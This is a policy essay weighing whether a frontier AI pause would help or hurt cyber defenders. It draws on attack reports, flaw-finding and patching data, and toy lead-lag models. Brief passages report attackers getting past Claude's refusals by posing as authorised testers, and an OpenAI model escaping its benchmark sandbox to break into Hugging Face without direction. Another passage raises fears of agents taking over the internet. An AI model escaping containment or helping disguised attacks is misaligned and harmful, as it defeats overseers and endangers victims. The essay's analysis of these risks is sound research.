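The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its users' conversations and report it, but nobody can do this for a model running on an attacker's own machine. The victim often cannot identify the model either. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that left a log of more than 17,000 actions by an AI agent, but the company could not tell at the time whether the agent used a closed or an open-weight model.

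Researchers therefore learn about such attacks mainly when attackers are careless. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered one operation because the attacker's AI agent started a file server that exposed its own working files. The security company CrowdStrike could study four other groups because they had left their servers open, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

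Five exposed groups would imply about 100 in total if one group in 20 made this kind of mistake, and about 1,000 if one in 200 did. Nobody knows the true fraction, and the most careful groups are the least likely to be found. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### Attacks that used DeepSeek's models

In the operation that Unit 42 discovered, a Chinese-speaking attacker ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, a freely available harness. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a session in which the agent chose its own targets after a single human prompt. The agent found 84 live installations of one program, judged that probably none could be exploited, and then searched for more widely used software and recently published exploit code.

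The model did the searching and planning, but its attacks failed because ordinary security settings on the targets blocked them. Working by hand, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven more, according to Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The exposed files included keys for online services, so the attacker may have reached DeepSeek through a hosting company instead of running a private copy. If so, the host could in principle have seen the requests and blocked them.

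A second campaign combined open and closed models. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers holding attackers' scripts and logs, along with the source code of their victims' software. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Anthropic's closed coding agent, Claude Code, to rework exploits, think through ways past defences and generate fake login pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked financial firms. V4-Pro had done well on AISI's short tasks but poorly on a simulated network, and in this campaign people used it for parts of an attack.

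The four groups that CrowdStrike studied were active between May and August. They relied mostly on Claude but also used DeepSeek's models, and they often got past refusals by presenting their work as authorised security testing. One group compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. Two of the groups showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets. This is consistent with models helping weaker attackers, although these groups might have succeeded without the models.

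Reports of "open-source AI" in an attack do not always refer to open-weight models. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says that suspected Chinese hackers used open-source models, but Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* identifies the open-source components as two harnesses, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which can also run closed models. Taiwan's government confirmed the attack, but the attack is weak evidence about open-weight models unless investigators can establish which model the hackers used.

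### Do criminals need new exploits?

Most of these attackers did not use previously unknown flaws. Sanabria argues that ordinary criminals have little reason to look for such flaws, because flaws that have been public for years still get them into enough systems. In September he saw evidence that attackers used AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an operation, but not that they routinely used it to create zero-days, exploits for flaws that have no fix yet. On this view, GLM-5.3's success at writing browser exploits is weak evidence about the average break-in.

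CrowdStrike's figures complicate the argument because they show that some attackers do want new flaws, and want them quickly. SiliconANGLE reports that zero-day exploitation rose 42 percent in the year before CrowdStrike's latest report. In the first half of 2026, when someone published sample exploit code for a flaw, attackers were using it within 48 hours in 88 percent of the cases CrowdStrike observed.

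But those attackers could start from someone else's code. A model that can write exploits would matter more for the many flaws that become public without sample code, because it could make those just as quick to attack.

Models could also make crime worse without finding anything new. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that privately run agents could help with many tasks at once. One person might then supervise several break-ins at the same time. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job, so he would probably not disagree.

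### Which attacks would have happened anyway

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, has come closest to measuring uplift in real attacks. It found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to write malware, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026) reports that the groups favoured DeepSeek because it performed well, cost little and had relatively weak restrictions on hacking.

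This compares before and after, without similar groups that didn't use AI. The groups could have hired more people or received new orders over the same period, or TeamT5 could have become better at spotting them. The finding is also about the number of attacks, while hacking tests measure a model's chance of success. If AI mostly saves labour, its main effect could be on the number of attempts, which no benchmark measures.

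Even a complete record of attacks would not show what the attackers would have done without an open-weight model. Some would have used Claude or ChatGPT, as several of these groups did. Others would have worked more slowly by hand or chosen fewer targets. Researchers cannot randomly assign criminals to go without a model, so field reports can show that open-weight models were used in real attacks but not how many attacks they caused.

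### Biology

No major AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) predicts how the first major AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attack might happen.

That record offers limited reassurance, because biological attacks were already very rare before language models existed. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 over about 50 years, or roughly 0.7 a year. At that rate, about half of all years would pass without an attack. If models had doubled the rate, about a quarter of years still would. A deliberate pandemic, the outcome people fear most, is rarer still, so there is no past rate to compare with.

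Planning a biological attack is also harder to observe than hacking. A hacker has to access the victim's network and usually leaves traces there, but someone asking a downloaded model about virology may leave none outside their own computer. It is not publicly known how many people have tried to plan an attack this way, or whether any of them got further than they would have with a search engine. The laboratory trials and expert exercises remain the main evidence for biology.

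### Finding flaws with Mythos and GLM-5.3

Defenders have more reason than attackers to publish their results. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations have used Claude Mythos Preview since April to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

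Anthropic sells the model and published these totals itself, and outsiders cannot check most of them. It gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91 percent were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62 percent. If the partners' totals rest on similar ratings by the model, the number of serious flaws could be well below 10,000.

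Public disclosures of serious software flaws rose at about the same time. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws) that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Glasswing probably accounts for much of the increase, although other AI tools were improving too.

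Open-weight models can do some of this work. Z.ai reports 2,436 flaws found with GLM-5.3, and Axios reported that over 1,000 of them were high or critical severity. When noze examined Z.ai's public ledger on 18 August, one security firm had submitted 56 percent of the findings, so the total reflects that firm's skill and effort as well as the model's capability. The total cannot fairly be compared with Glasswing's 10,000, because the participants, software and length of the search all differed.

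The GLM-5.3 findings date from before Z.ai published the weights, so defenders had a head start. But Z.ai's planned two-week delay was much shorter than the roughly four months Glasswing's partners had before an open-weight model of similar ability appeared.

GLM-5.3's lower price could attract defenders who cannot afford the leading closed models. The chief executive of the web hosting company Vercel, whose engineers tried the model as a scanner, expects the price to make it helpful to defenders, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws.

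### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used an open-weight model while responding to the July break-in. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the attacker was an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment during a hacking benchmark and broken into the company's systems without any human direction.

To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face first sent its logs to closed models through their developers' services. The logs were full of real attack code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The company then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage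 from decoys. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no sensitive data left its systems.

The saving is the company's own estimate, since no second team did the same job by hand. GLM-5.2's documented role was in the investigation, so the case does not show that an open-weight model can stop an attack. According to the later timeline, Hugging Face's alarms went off during the intrusion, but its systems ranked them too low and did not connect them in time.

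The case does show that safeguards can delay defenders when they need help urgently. Developers can reduce these delays by approving security staff in advance, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some restrictions for professionals. Defenders who have not applied before a break-in may still prefer a model they can run immediately.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told reporters that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more, according to a Next Web article. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. They disagree largely about how fast defenders can act on what they learn, and past software fixes provide some evidence on this.

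### From discovery to an installed fix

Before a model's report of a flaw can protect users, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and tell the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write, test and release a fix, and users have to install it. Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard that tracks the open-source flaws its models have found through every step except installation.

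| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. On 22 May they had fixed only 6 percent (97 of 1,596), according to the dashboard figures that Openwall (2026) quoted. But the number of unfixed reported flaws grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500 over the next five months, because maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

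Not all of these reports need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 without outside review, some because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and warns that they may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports, saying they were not security flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also found 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, which may explain part of the difference. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

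VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number fits Sanabria's view that criminals can manage without new flaws, but it could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before anyone else found them. The ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates suggest that other people would have found some of these flaws without Anthropic's help.

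Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and slower fixes could not yet be counted.

People are the bottleneck in both review and repair. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities as of 8 October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the models had added almost 9,000 more, and reviewers had dealt with only about 400. Much of the repair work falls to volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

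Organisations that control their own code patch flaws much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, and many companies were working at once, but the companies also had paid staff and did not have to wait for anyone else to accept their changes.

The final step, installing the fix, is the least well measured. Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until maintainers release a fix, so it does not show how many users have installed it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, which could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but each device remains exposed until its manufacturer passes on the update and someone installs it.

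Public fixes can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. The software industry usually allows 90 days before publishing details of a flaw. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. The shorter deadline may push maintainers to act sooner, but if they miss it, a flaw could become public before they have a fix.

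## Whether a pause would leave defenders worse off

During a frontier pause, attackers would keep the open-weight models they already had, while defenders would go without the better models that developers would otherwise have built. The case against a pause on these grounds has five premises:

1. Released models already help attackers do serious harm.
2. That help would last, or grow, during a pause.
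3. Defenders need better models than today's.
4. Defenders would put better models to use in time.
5. Going without them would do more harm than the pause would prevent.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes most of the argument that a pause would leave defenders worse off. Saxe notes that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can remove the models' safety training and train them further in hacking. Restricting the best closed models would therefore mainly hurt defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing hardware and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe was objecting to limits on who may use new models, but the reasoning extends to a pause, which would keep new models from defenders altogether. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use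 It*, made a related appeal in August, after a presidential memorandum on AI and national security.

### What released models add to attacks today

Recent open-weight models can clearly do dangerous work. GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox, and hackers have used DeepSeek's models against governments and companies. It is much less clear how much extra harm has resulted.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) treats the release of GLM-5.3 as a test of his argument, made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He thought break-ins would have increased, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. By contrast, the podcast host Rob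 Wiblin said in April that it would be a disaster if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

A wave of critical software flaws followed in October, which some people called "Black October", and incident responders were reportedly overstretched. Lambert largely kept his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. Neither the quiet month nor October is strong evidence, because attackers may need longer than a month to adopt a new model, and a surge in disclosed flaws could mean that defenders are finding them first.

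Saxe also thinks that AI has so far mostly helped attackers do familiar things, such as reconnaissance and phishing, and that no crisis has arrived. That weakens the case against a pause. If open-weight models do little harm, defenders can wait for better ones. If they do a lot, the next generation is a bigger worry, because open-weight developers have been matching closed models within months. Anyone who opposes a pause because attackers' present models are dangerous has to argue that defenders would gain more from the next generation than attackers would.

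The four hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied relied mostly on Claude, although Saxe expected attackers to avoid relying on closed models, where companies can monitor and block them. A pause would therefore also deny some attackers the better closed models they would otherwise have used.

The evidence that released models already help is weaker for biology. A retrained open-weight model roughly matched o3 on virology questions, but access to o3 and similar models did not measurably help beginners complete a laboratory workflow.

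### What could still improve during a pause

The best open-weight models are below the ceiling that a frontier pause would set, so their developers could keep improving them up to that ceiling.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI, and 59 days later announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. Further training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score. The model's hacking ability improved faster than Z.ai expected.

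According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model with the reinforcement learning method it had used for GLM-5.2, but on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Its staff could not build enough workspaces, so they had AI agents build some of them and a separate agent grade the attempts. Existing models can evidently do some of the work of training their successors. Z.ai meant to make the model better at finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended.

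Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found something similar with an earlier pair of Z.ai models. GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5, but it stood out in his tests and matched Anthropic's closed model, Opus. Other open-weight models trailed Opus on harder software, but a good harness closed most of the gap.

A pause that banned only the training of large new base models would have allowed both GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3. To keep open-weight models from becoming more capable, a pause would also have to cover further training, which takes fewer machines and is harder to detect. Further training does not always work, as OpenAI found when it retrained gpt-oss for hacking, and the gains from one base model may eventually run out. But it would be unsafe to assume that attackers' models would stop improving during a pause.

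Users can also get more from a model by running it for longer. In the ExploitGym results on Z.ai's model page for GLM-5.3, raising the time limit per task from two hours to six increased Kimi K3's successes from 36 to 70 and GLM-5.3's from 105 to 130. Cheaper hardware has a similar effect. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same attack would cost about a quarter less after a year-long pause, and defenders' computing costs would fall by the same proportion.

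### A simple model of lead and lag

A hypothetical example shows how a pause affects attackers and defenders. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, which is within the range testers have measured for hacking. Defenders use the best model of either kind, and attackers use only open-weight ones. If we measure capability in months of progress at the usual pace and set the best closed model at 0 on the day the pause begins, the best open-weight model starts at −6.

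| Twelve months later | Defenders' best model | Attackers' best model | Defenders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| Pause for all developers | 0 | 0 | None |
| Pause for closed developers only | 6 | 6 | None |

Without a pause, both sides advance and defenders keep their lead. If the pause applies to everyone, open-weight developers reach the ceiling after six months and stop there. Defenders have lost their lead by then, but after a year attackers' models are six months less advanced than they would have been without the pause.

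If the pause applies only to closed developers, open-weight developers keep improving their models past the ceiling. Attackers end the year with the same models they would have had without the pause. Defenders can download those models too, so they don't fall behind, but they lose their lead and gain nothing from the pause.

In this example, open-weight models improve for the first six months of a pause just as they would have without one, because their developers are only catching up with what already exists. A pause of six months or less therefore doesn't hold attackers back until after it ends. If a universal pause lasts twelve months and the usual lag then returns, closed models will be at 6 by month 18 and open-weight models still at 0, compared with 18 and 12 without the pause. Defenders will have regained their six-month lead, and attackers will be a year behind where they would have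 been.

The example assumes that open-weight developers can advance just as fast without a closed model to follow, which may not be true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a July company statement that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier. If open-weight developers slowed to half speed once they had nobody left to copy, they would reach 3 instead of 6 after a year. Even a pause by closed developers alone would then slow attackers a little.

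### Who would have to stop

The answer therefore depends largely on whether a pause could cover open-weight developers, the strongest of which are Chinese. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* sets out the standard objection that if America paused and China did not, China would catch up, and that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. President Trump rejected a slowdown for this reason in September, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Beijing called the proposals fearmongering. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will slow down too.

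A pause would be easier to enforce on the training of frontier models than on small-scale AI development. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing cluster needed to train a new frontier model. Governments can find a building full of hundreds of thousands of chips far more easily than eight chips in a basement. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

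A pause could therefore be reasonably effective at preventing a large new base model but much less so at preventing another GLM-5.3. The real outcome would then fall somewhere between the second and last rows of the table.

### Does danger follow the gap or the level?

In the example, a universal pause reduces the defenders' lead from six months to zero and attackers' capability from 6 to 0. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether the defenders' lead or the attackers' capability determines the harm.

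#### Hacking

The strongest case for caring about the gap is in hacking, because defenders can find and remove a flaw before attackers can find it. If defenders have a six-month lead and take two months to find a flaw and install the fix, the flaw is gone four months before attackers could use it. If that work takes nine months, attackers have three months to exploit the flaw, so a longer lead would protect more people.

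But the loss of the defenders' lead in the example is less alarming than it looks, because attackers get each ability of today's closed models six months after defenders did, with or without a pause. After that, a universal pause stops both sides from getting new abilities. Defenders would have more and more time to fix the flaws that existing models can find, while attackers could not download a model that finds harder ones. Programmers would keep introducing new flaws, but a company can scan its own code before anyone else sees it.

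Equal models would be a bigger problem in a direct contest, such as spotting an intruder who is already inside the network, because the defender has no head start and a better model could make the difference. Defenders also face skilled people and governments, who can find flaws that today's models miss. A government could also train a stronger model in secret, and Anthropic's statement suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a government never publishes. Defenders would be badly placed if they had paused and such a government had not.

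The absolute level of attackers' capability matters more for systems that people rarely or never repair. A hospital scanner that no longer receives updates will have the same flaws in two years as it has today, however good the defenders' models are. Its safety depends on what attackers can do and whether anyone isolates or replaces it.

#### Biology

Biology gives a stronger reason to care about how capable attackers are, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could quickly help people weaponise pandemic viruses using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as an example. Amodei shares his company's commercial interest in doubts about open models, but he is right that defence would be slower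 than attack.

Suppose a defence takes three years to put in place, and closed models reach a dangerous level six months before open-weight ones do. Starting work when closed models reach that level still leaves two and a half years of exposure to open-weight models. A one-year lead would leave two years. If a pause holds models below the dangerous level for a year, and governments start building the defence anyway, exposure falls by a year, and nobody has a dangerous model during the pause.

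One argument against a pause is that stronger models could help design vaccines against pathogens that weaker models can help people create. But someone would still have to test each vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring for outbreaks also depend more on money, laws and equipment than on stronger models.

A pause would do much less good if released models were already past the dangerous level, because nobody can recall them. The only remaining protection would then be to build defences as fast as possible.

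### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher, calls the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI also describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, and its tests suggest the lag is getting shorter. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 7 months for the ones it tested in 2026.

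Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so relatively few organisations can reach it. But the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. A capability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Permanently keeping a fixed capability from terrorists would therefore require controls that became more intrusive and less effective over time.

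A pause at the frontier would delay the next capability in closed models, giving defenders time to deal with one problem before another arrives. It would not lengthen the time before open-weight models match what closed models can already do, since open-weight developers could keep catching up.

Toner suggests using that time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include DNA screening, vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Few of these measures require a better model than we have now, which counts against the premise that defenders mainly need new models.

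In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend the same general approach of reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread. They think controlling what people build will become less feasible as the number of developers of advanced AI grows.

Toner supports delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer and improving forecasting so that preparation can start earlier. But she warns that the buffer may still be too short. New techniques could suddenly make already released models much better at hacking. Something close to this happened when Z.ai, the developer rather than an attacker, retrained the base model it had used for GLM-5.2.

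### When more capability helps the defence

Saxe and Amodei disagree about whether broad access to better models favours defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains how both could be right at different times. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

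A toy calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, *p*, and defenders fix everything they find. An attacker can use only the flaws that the attacker found and the defender missed:

usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each independently find 10 percent of them, the attackers have 9 they can use, because defenders have fixed the other one. If each side finds half, the attackers have 25. At 90 percent they have 9 again, because defenders have already fixed most of what the attackers find. Better models for both sides would therefore first increase the number of usable flaws and then reduce it.

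The improvement depends on users installing the fixes. If they install only half of them, the attacker's share of usable flaws becomes *p* × (1 − *p*/2), which never falls as *p* rises.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

Better models could therefore keep making things worse for as long as installation remains slow. The calculation overstates how many flaws only the attacker would know about, because two sides using similar models would tend to find the same ones. But it also understates the danger, because an attacker often needs only one of the nine flaws.

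The calculation also shows that the effect of a pause depends on its timing. A pause at the peak could hold defenders in their worst position, whereas an earlier one would keep attackers from getting stronger. Nobody knows where software is on this curve, and the answer probably differs between a browser whose developers search it constantly for flaws and an office router that hardly anyone has examined. Defenders would also continue to find more flaws during a pause, because they could keep searching with existing models.

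In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) gives reasons to expect stronger AI to favour attackers, although AI has so far helped defenders on balance. The best models are expensive to run, which matters more to defenders because they have more to check. If a thorough check costs $400, a defender with 10,000 systems has to pay $4 million to check them all, while an attacker can choose ten and pay $4,000. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes better. A defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network has caused the damage it was supposed to prevent, but a criminal whose agent crashes the wrong computer may not care. Withers also expects that AI able to carry out a whole attack will remove the months of human work that have limited large cyber operations.

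Withers argues that governments can shape the balance between attackers and defenders by funding defensive research. Saxe, on the other side of the debate, thinks defenders have more to gain from AI because a skilled and well-funded team can already get into almost any organisation. If that is true, AI helps the best attackers little, but it may help the much larger number of mediocre ones a lot.

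History provides limited evidence on this question. One reassuring argument relies on the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict, but *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that these deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence. A weapon that strongly favoured attackers could leave the death rate unchanged if it also made people more afraid to start wars.

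### Do defenders need better models, and would they use them?

Supporters of a pause can reply that defenders are far from making full use of the models they already have. Claude models have found tens of thousands of possible flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of those reported to them by November. A model that found twice as many would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

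Suppose AI progress makes 100 more flaws in a body of software findable each month, and its maintainers can fix 60. The backlog grows by 40 a month, or 480 a year, however large the defenders' lead is. If a pause stopped new flaws from becoming findable, the maintainers could clear 720 flaws from the backlog in a year, so they could catch up even without better tools.

This reply fails if better models speed up the repair of flaws more than their discovery. A model that could write, test and explain a fix well enough for a volunteer to accept it quickly might raise the repair rate from 60 to 120 a month, and the backlog would then shrink without a pause. Business customers who control their own code have already used a closed model to fix flaws much faster than volunteers do. But factories would still have to reboot their computers, and router owners would still have to install updates, before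 the fixes protected them.

Those last steps are slow even for well-run projects. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. Half of them had been public for at least 19 days before Mozilla released the version that contained them. Mozilla later switched to weekly updates, which required no new model. Other companies typically take many weeks or months to deal with a flaw.

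Saxe's own list of priorities supports the same conclusion. It includes administrator pages that anyone on the internet can reach, accounts protected only by a password, software with known flaws, and networks without internal barriers. Organisations have known how to fix all of these for years. AI could reduce the work involved, but today's models can probably already do much of it.

A better reason for defenders to want new models is that today's models cannot find some flaws. However, an attacker who has only today's models will usually miss those flaws too. Under a universal pause, defenders would need better models mainly against expert human attackers, against governments that broke the pause, and when responding to an intruder in real time. If the pause did not cover open-weight developers, attackers' models would keep improving, and defenders would need better models much more generally.

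After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Brockman, warned that open-weight models near the state of the art in hacking would probably make threats grow significantly faster. Opponents of a pause can cite this warning as a reason to give defenders better tools soon, while supporters can cite it as a reason to stop developing capabilities that open-weight developers can match a few months later.

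### Weighing the losses

Amodei's main reasons for slowing down, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), have little to do with defenders' lead over hackers. He worries that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that developers could lose control of what results. After the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two to make models safer could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

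He also says that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from the weak models of the time. Today's models give them plenty to study. AI safety researchers would therefore have a use for the extra time, but security teams would need their own plan for it.

These losses can only be compared roughly. Withers cites estimates that cybercrime costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and probably more than $1 trillion with indirect costs such as security spending. Suppose a year-long pause raised a $1 trillion total by 10 percent, or $100 billion. To offset that, the pause would have to reduce the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 20 percentage points, or the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one point. People who think AI could cause a severe pandemic or escape human control will accept a considerable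 rise in ordinary cybercrime to make either less likely, but people who consider those dangers remote will not.

The 10 percent figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. It would depend on how much defenders would have gained from a year of better models, minus what attackers would have gained from them.

### Options short of a full pause

Developers can give defenders a head start without stopping development. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Z.ai gave a shorter head start with GLM-5.3. Anthropic and OpenAI also make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. Axios reports that Z.ai presented the eventual open release of GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders too.

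How much early access helps depends on how open-weight developers make progress. Suppose a company gives defenders a new model three months before selling it to the public. If open-weight developers learn mainly by copying public models, and take six months to do so, defenders get a nine-month lead. If those developers advance independently, they will match the model just as soon as they would have without the delay, and early access will mainly keep it, for those three months, from attackers who would have misused the public service.

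Early access also leaves out most defenders. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and may divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable infrastructure. Small hospitals and volunteer maintainers are unlikely to be among the first partners, although many of them need the most help. Saxe would prefer to make the best closed models widely available and monitor them for abuse.

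In the simple model, delaying open releases looks better than a pause. If open-weight developers waited an extra six months before publishing each model, then after a year attackers would have models at level 0, as under a universal pause, but defenders would be at level 12, a twelve-month lead. But the policy would need the cooperation of the same open-weight developers who make a pause difficult, and people who need private models, as Hugging Face did during its investigation, would have to wait longer for new ones. Closed models would also keep improving, and the policy would not address their dangers.

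Mandatory testing could impose such delays selectively. Amodei wants governments to require that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, be tested for hacking, biological and control risks before release. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models and acknowledges that effective testing would have to include China. In the summer, the White House's reviews were voluntary, and The Next Web reported that they covered certain closed models but no open ones yet.

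Amodei's broader proposal is to slow frontier AI development without halting it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier in general.

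In the simple model, halving the pace of closed models could help or hurt defenders, depending on whether open-weight developers slow down too. If they mostly follow closed developers and remain six months behind, defenders still have six months to repair each newly findable flaw, and only half as many flaws become findable in that time. If they continue at full speed on their own, they catch up after twelve months and defenders lose their head start. Which case is closer to the truth depends largely on how much of their progress Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot owe to copying closed models, and people familiar with the industry disagree about that.
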